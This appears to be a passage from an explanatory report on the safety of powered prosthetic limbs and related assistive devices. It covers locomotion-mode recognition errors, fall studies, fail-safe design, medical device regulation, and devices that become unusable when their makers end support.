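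Some errors were so minor that users didn't notice them, according to NC State's *Researchers Study Impact of Power Prosthetic Failures on Amputees* (2014). These were mostly brief errors, or errors that occurred when the user had no weight on the leg. Longer errors, and errors under load, were more noticeable. The other important factor was how much the error changed the mechanical work done by the knee:

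W = ∫ τω dt

Work is the joint's torque multiplied by its speed, added up over time. If the controller misclassifies level ground as a ramp while the foot is taking the wearer's weight, the knee may bend too far. If it misclassifies walking as standing while the foot is in the air, the knee may not bend enough and the toe can catch.

The group proposed judging recognisers by their "critical errors", the ones that disturb the user's balance, as well as their accuracy. A recogniser that makes 30 harmless errors a day is safer than one that makes a single error a day at the top of the stairs.

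Zhang and colleagues next tested how late a prosthetic knee can change its settings. The participants were again five able-bodied people and two amputees, who walked onto and off a ramp while the researchers switched the knee's mode by hand. The researchers tried ten switching times for each of four transitions, three times each, for a total of 120 trials per person. Everyone completed every transition without stopping, although some switching times made them unstable.

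For each transition, the researchers found a safe window of about three or four phases of the stride. For the able-bodied walkers, the window ran from just before the artificial foot left the old surface until it landed on the new one. The two amputees had nearly the same window. A recogniser can therefore wait for more evidence as long as it decides before the window closes, and a test should not count that delay as an error.

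The walkers also reported every loss of balance that the measurements of body movement showed, and some that the measurements did not. A maker that relies only on motion capture could therefore miss errors that make people distrust their leg.

These studies are small, and everyone wore a harness. The ramp sloped at 8 degrees, so the safe window may be shorter on stairs. *Control strategies for active lower extremity prosthetics and orthotics*, a review, explains that confusing two similar tasks, such as level walking and going up a ramp, often does little harm, but confusing level walking with going down stairs is much more dangerous.

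Naseri, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Association of Quantitative Gait Stability Metrics With User Perception*, tested seven people with above-knee amputations. They introduced about 168 faults per person into a powered knee, each lasting 200 milliseconds, and asked the wearers to rate how unstable each fault felt. Two measurements tracked the ratings best: how the pressure moved along the foot, and the combined momentum of the thigh and shank around the knee. Wearable sensors can measure both, so a future knee might estimate when its wearer feels unstable and respond. The researchers adjusted the faults for each person beforehand to produce different ratings, so the results cannot show how often ordinary errors would feel dangerous.

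Makers can avoid some recognition errors by letting the wearer choose the mode with a remote control or a particular movement. The review suggests that this is why many commercial devices use manual switching. But manual switching can fail too. *Toward personalizing prosthesis prescription* (Herrin, Kestur and colleagues, 2025) reports that many participants struggled to activate the stair mode of a commercial powered knee, even after training and a week of use at home. A test should therefore also count times when the wearer wanted the device's help and could not get it.

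### When the limb and its wearer disagree

A limb that reacts by itself can help in emergencies, when the wearer has no time to choose a mode. King and colleagues built a powered knee that detects a trip, tracks the leg's movement for 20 milliseconds, and then selects one of two natural reactions. In the first, the knee bends further and the foot steps over the obstacle. In the second, the foot goes straight down and clears the obstacle on the next stride.

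Three people with above-knee amputations walked on a treadmill while the researchers dropped 16-kilogram steel blocks in their path. Goggles and headphones kept them from noticing the blocks, and they counted backwards in sevens as a distraction. The table gives the share of trips from which they recovered without falling or needing substantial support from the harness:

| Wearer | With their own unpowered knee | With the powered knee |
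|---|---|---|
| **1** | 50% | 100% |
| **2** | 75% | 69% |
| **3** | 100% | 50% |

The powered knee never buckled, and it improved several measures of balance, but it did not reduce falls overall. Wearers 2 and 3 sometimes put their foot down after the knee had already started to step over the block. Wearer 2 was born with a limb difference and had probably never used the stepping-over reaction on that side. With his usual knee, Wearer 3 recovered by turning sideways and shuffling until he was steady. With the powered knee he didn't turn, and he fell every time a block hit his foot mid-swing.

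The percentages are somewhat biased against the powered knee. The researchers tested it with a larger share of trips early in the swing, which are the hardest to recover from, and each wearer had as few as three trips on their own knee. These differences don't explain wearer 3's falls in mid-swing, though. The researchers had modelled the knee's reactions on those of able-bodied people, and a reaction that works for them can be wrong for someone who has spent 49 years learning a different one. Wearer 2 had the most practice sessions, yet their reactions conflicted with the knee's most often, so more practice of the same kind may not be enough.

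Artificial hands can share control too. In some designs, the wearer starts a grip with a muscle signal, and the hand uses sensors in its fingers to adjust the force so that the object doesn't slip. If the wearer passes a glass to a friend, the sensors might register the friend's pull as slipping, and the hand would tighten its grip just when the wearer wants to let go. A requirement for shared control should say whether the wearer or the device takes priority in such a conflict, and how quickly. A clear signal to open should probably override a hand's automatic grip. Priority is harder to decide for an artificial knee because the wearer may have no time to give a signal.

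### What happens to falls in ordinary use

The best evidence on falls comes from microprocessor knees, which adjust their resistance but have no motor. Hanger Clinic's *ASsessing Clinical outcomes with microprocEssor kNee uTilization in a K2 population* summarises a randomised trial of 107 people over 65 with above-knee amputations and limited mobility. Over a year, those with a microprocessor knee reported about one fall and two near-falls each, compared with about three falls and six near-falls for those with an ordinary knee.

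The O&P EDGE's *MPKs Enhance Safety, QOL for Senior K2 Ambulators* (2025) adds that 54 people received the microprocessor knee, an Ottobock Kenevo, and 53 received the ordinary kind. The microprocessor group also became less likely to avoid activities for fear of falling. A knee that makes its wearer confident enough to go out prevents a harm that a count of falls would miss. That confidence might also make falls more likely, since people who walk more have more chances to fall, so the lower number of falls is especially encouraging.

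Some caution is warranted because Ottobock helped run the study and employs two of its six authors, and because participants counted their own falls while knowing which knee they had. Reports of the study also differ on the size of the effect. Amplitude's *MPKs Make K2 Amputees Happier, Safer* states that the microprocessor group fell half as often, not a third as often. Rounding could explain the difference, because averages of 1.4 and 2.6, for instance, round to 1 and 3.

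*Degree of Safety Against Falls Provided by 4 Different Prosthetic Knee Types* (Palumbo, Randi and colleagues, 2022), an Italian study without manufacturer funding, had a similar result. It used the records of 815 people who stayed at a prosthetics centre between 2011 and 2017. People with hydraulic or pneumatic knees fell 2.44 times as often as those with microprocessor knees (95% interval 1.20 to 4.96). The researchers adjusted for differences between the patients, but clinicians had chosen the knees to suit each patient, so some of the effect may come from differences that were not recorded. The patients were also in supervised rehabilitation, where conditions differ from those at home.

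Powered knees have much less evidence behind them. Lathouwers, Maricot and colleagues (2025), in *User accommodation to an active microprocessor-controlled knee*, state that evaluation studies are lacking. Herrin and colleagues gave ten people three commercial knees in random order, each for about a week at home:

| Knee | Falls | Days of use | Average days per fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Power Knee (powered)** | 6 | 83 | 14 |
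| **C-Leg (unpowered)** | 3 | 75 | 25 |
| **Rheo Knee (unpowered)** | 1 | 70 | 70 |

The difference was not statistically significant, and one person had three of the six falls on the powered knee. Most participants had used Ottobock knees like the C-Leg for at least a year, and none had tried the Power Knee before, so unfamiliarity may have contributed to the falls. The study therefore cannot show that the powered knee is more dangerous, but it also gives no evidence that the knee is as safe. Its maker should not cite the trial of older people as proof of safety, because that trial tested a different technology.

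Claims about prevented deaths are even weaker. *Economic benefits of microprocessor controlled prosthetic knees* estimates 22 major injurious falls per 1,000 wearers a year with microprocessor knees and 104 with other knees, but these figures come from a simulation, not a count of actual falls.

To compare a powered knee with an unpowered one properly, a study needs more wearers and more time. Suppose that people fall twice a year on average with the unpowered knee, and that researchers want to detect a halving. If falls are independent and E is the number expected at the old rate, the calculation used for robotaxi deaths gives

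0.5E > 1.645 × √(0.5E), so E > 5.4

That is fewer than three years of use in total, but a real trial would need more. The calculation treats the old rate as known, gives only an even chance of detecting the improvement, and does not account for some people falling far more than others. A real trial also needs a comparison group. The trial of older people, with 107 participants for a year, is closer to a realistic size.

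### Should a failing limb lock or let go?

An artificial limb has no single safe state, because what it should do after a failure depends on what its wearer is doing:

| Situation | Lock or hold | Swing free or release |
|---|---|---|
| **Standing on the leg** | The leg supports the wearer | The knee may buckle |
| **Swinging the leg forward** | The toe may catch on the ground | The leg can swing, but may not be straight when it lands |
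| **Carrying a hot drink** | The cup stays upright | The drink spills |
| **Holding a moving machine or a child's hand** | The wearer cannot let go | The hand comes free |

Some people already use a prosthetic knee that, as Palumbo and colleagues explain, locks when it is straight and stays locked until the wearer releases it by hand to sit down. It cannot buckle, but the wearer has to walk with a stiff leg. The study found no significant difference in falls between locked knees and any other type. People with locked knees were about 71 years old on average, while those with microprocessor knees were about 55, so the comparison depends heavily on the adjustment for patients' health.

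A reasonable default for a failing prosthetic knee is to resist bending strongly. The wearer can still stand on it, and if it gives way, it bends slowly instead of collapsing. The controller should also warn the wearer, for example by vibrating, because a knee that resists bending as the leg swings forward can cause a trip. On stairs, the warning should come while the battery still has enough charge for the wearer to finish the climb.

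This resistance should not depend on the motor, the recogniser or the main battery. A spring-loaded valve that closes when power fails would meet the requirement. The designer also has to check what happens if the power fails while the knee is already bent, because resistance to further movement would then keep it from straightening.

When a prosthetic hand fails, it is usually better for it to keep its grip than to let go, but the wearer also needs a way to open it without power. A mechanical release that the other hand can reach would do this, but someone who has lost both hands may need one they can press against a table or operate with a foot.

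### What the medical device rules require

IEC 60601-1, the general safety standard for medical electrical equipment, separates "basic safety" from "essential performance". Basic safety means that physical hazards, such as shocks and burns, pose no unacceptable risk in normal use or after any single fault. Essential performance covers clinical functions whose loss or deterioration would create an unacceptable risk. The concept of essential performance suits artificial limbs well because it treats a device's failure to help as a safety problem when somebody could get hurt.

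The maker has to decide which functions are essential. For a powered knee and hand, the decisions might look like this:

| Function | Essential? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Support the wearer's weight** | Yes | The wearer may fall without it |
| **Lift the wearer up a stair** | Probably not, if the knee gives a warning and still supports them | The wearer can climb one step at a time |
| **Keep hold of an object** | Yes, if the maker expects wearers to carry hot or sharp things | Dropping them could injure someone |
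| **Switch between types of grip** | Usually not | The wearer can use the other hand or try again |

A single-fault test would show what happens when a sensor breaks or a wire comes loose, but it would miss errors where the device misreads the user's intention, because nothing is broken. The maker therefore needs a separate limit on critical errors, such as one per 500,000 strides, with results for stairs, ramps and level ground.

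ISO 14971, the standard for managing the risks of medical devices, gives the procedure for setting such limits. The maker identifies hazards, estimates the risks, compares them with criteria it chose in advance, and reduces any that are too high. It then weighs the remaining risk against the benefits and keeps collecting information after sale. The standard does not set the acceptable level of risk, so a maker could follow every step and still choose a lenient limit. A buyer should therefore ask to see the criteria as well as the certificate.

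US law treats similar devices differently. Since 2014 the FDA has placed certain powered arms and powered leg exoskeletons in class II, with requirements specific to each type of device, called "special controls". For exoskeletons, these include clinical testing, software validation, durability tests and user training. An external knee component is generally in class I, the lowest class, and exempt from FDA review before sale. A powered knee with a learned recogniser may therefore reach wearers with less outside scrutiny than an exoskeleton, although an error in either can make someone fall.

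Learned recognisers also need updates because their input signals change. Muscle signals vary between sessions as electrodes shift and muscles tire. *An Adaptive Classification Strategy for Reliable Locomotion Mode Recognition* tested a recogniser that adjusts to such changes and found that it quickly recovered its accuracy. But a recogniser that keeps learning can also learn the wrong patterns, for instance if its wearer limps for a week because of a sore leg.

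The FDA can approve some changes to a device in advance through a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the intended changes, how the maker will test them, and what their effects and risks could be. For a recogniser, the plan might permit retraining on one wearer's data only if critical errors on stairs do not increase in a fixed set of tests. It might also require the knee to keep the old version in case the new one performs worse. The FDA approves these plans only as part of its review of a device, so the maker of a device exempt from review has to set and enforce these limits itself.

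The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify the EU's medical device rules and move medical devices to Section B of the AI Act's list of product laws. Section B already includes machinery and is exempt from most of the Act's high-risk requirements. The Commission argues that several current requirements are out of proportion to the risks of the devices and may lead small companies to withdraw products. Withdrawals would also be a safety problem if wearers lost access to better prosthetic knees. Makers should plan for the current rules until lawmakers decide.

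### Exoskeletons, braces and powered wheelchairs

An exoskeleton moves the wearer's legs, and if its joints don't line up with the wearer's, it can bend a leg in the wrong place. Many people with spinal cord injuries have fragile bones, and doctors have published case reports of leg fractures during exoskeleton use. Some wearers can't feel their legs and might not notice an injury at once, so training should include checking the legs after each session.

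The evidence is better for computer-controlled leg braces, which support a weak leg but do not drive it. Hanger Clinic's *A microprocessor stance and swing control orthosis improves balance* describes a trial in which 120 people used their usual brace and a computer-controlled one for three months each, in random order. They fell an average of 4.0 times with their usual brace and 1.1 times with the computer-controlled one. The standard deviation with the usual brace was 16.8, more than four times the average, so a few people must have fallen very often. The difference in averages is therefore a poor guide to how much a typical user would benefit.

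A powered wheelchair has a simpler safe state than a leg or an exoskeleton, since it can usually stop with its brakes on. Stopping can still be dangerous on a level crossing, so helpers need a way to release the brakes and push the chair. Automatic steering can also conflict with what the user intends. A chair that avoids obstacles may refuse to approach a table where its user wants to eat, or treat the edge of a ramp as a drop and stop halfway.

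Adverse-event reports can reveal such problems but not how common they are. The FDA publishes reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices, and warns against using them to calculate rates. Suppose one exoskeleton has 100 users and 5 reports of falls, while another has 2,000 users and 20 reports. The first has fewer reports in total but five times as many per user. Even this comparison would be unreliable, because some users may not report their falls and some may walk much more than others.

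Falls with artificial legs are especially easy to miss. Palumbo and colleagues note that national programmes for monitoring medical devices don't track falls by people wearing them. A wearer who falls may blame a wet floor, and neither the wearer nor the doctor may suspect the recogniser. An artificial knee could help by recording its sensor data for the few seconds before each fall, along with the task it had recognised. The wearer should control who sees this record, since it also shows where and how much they walk.

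### When the maker withdraws support

A device can also become unsafe, or useless, when its maker stops repairing it. The American company Second Sight sold a retinal implant that gave some blind people limited artificial vision, and more than 350 people received one. The company stopped supporting it around 2020 and nearly went out of business. Users whose equipment broke could no longer count on spare parts or repairs, and some were left with an implant in their eye that no longer worked.

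In 2024 a paralysed former jockey in the United States could no longer walk with his exoskeleton because of a small electrical fault in its wrist-worn controller. The exoskeleton's maker, Lifeward, at first refused to repair the device, which was more than five years old, but relented after a public campaign. The exoskeleton had injured nobody, so a definition of safety based only on injuries caused by the machine would not cover the user's loss of mobility.

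European law does little to protect people with artificial knees if the maker ends support, because the Cyber Resilience Act's rules on support periods cover connected forklifts but not artificial knees. Health services and insurers could fill this gap by buying only devices that come with a stated support period, spare parts for that long, and access for independent repairers to manuals and software if the maker closes or ends support. They could also require that basic functions, such as a knee's resistance to bending, keep working without the maker's app or servers.
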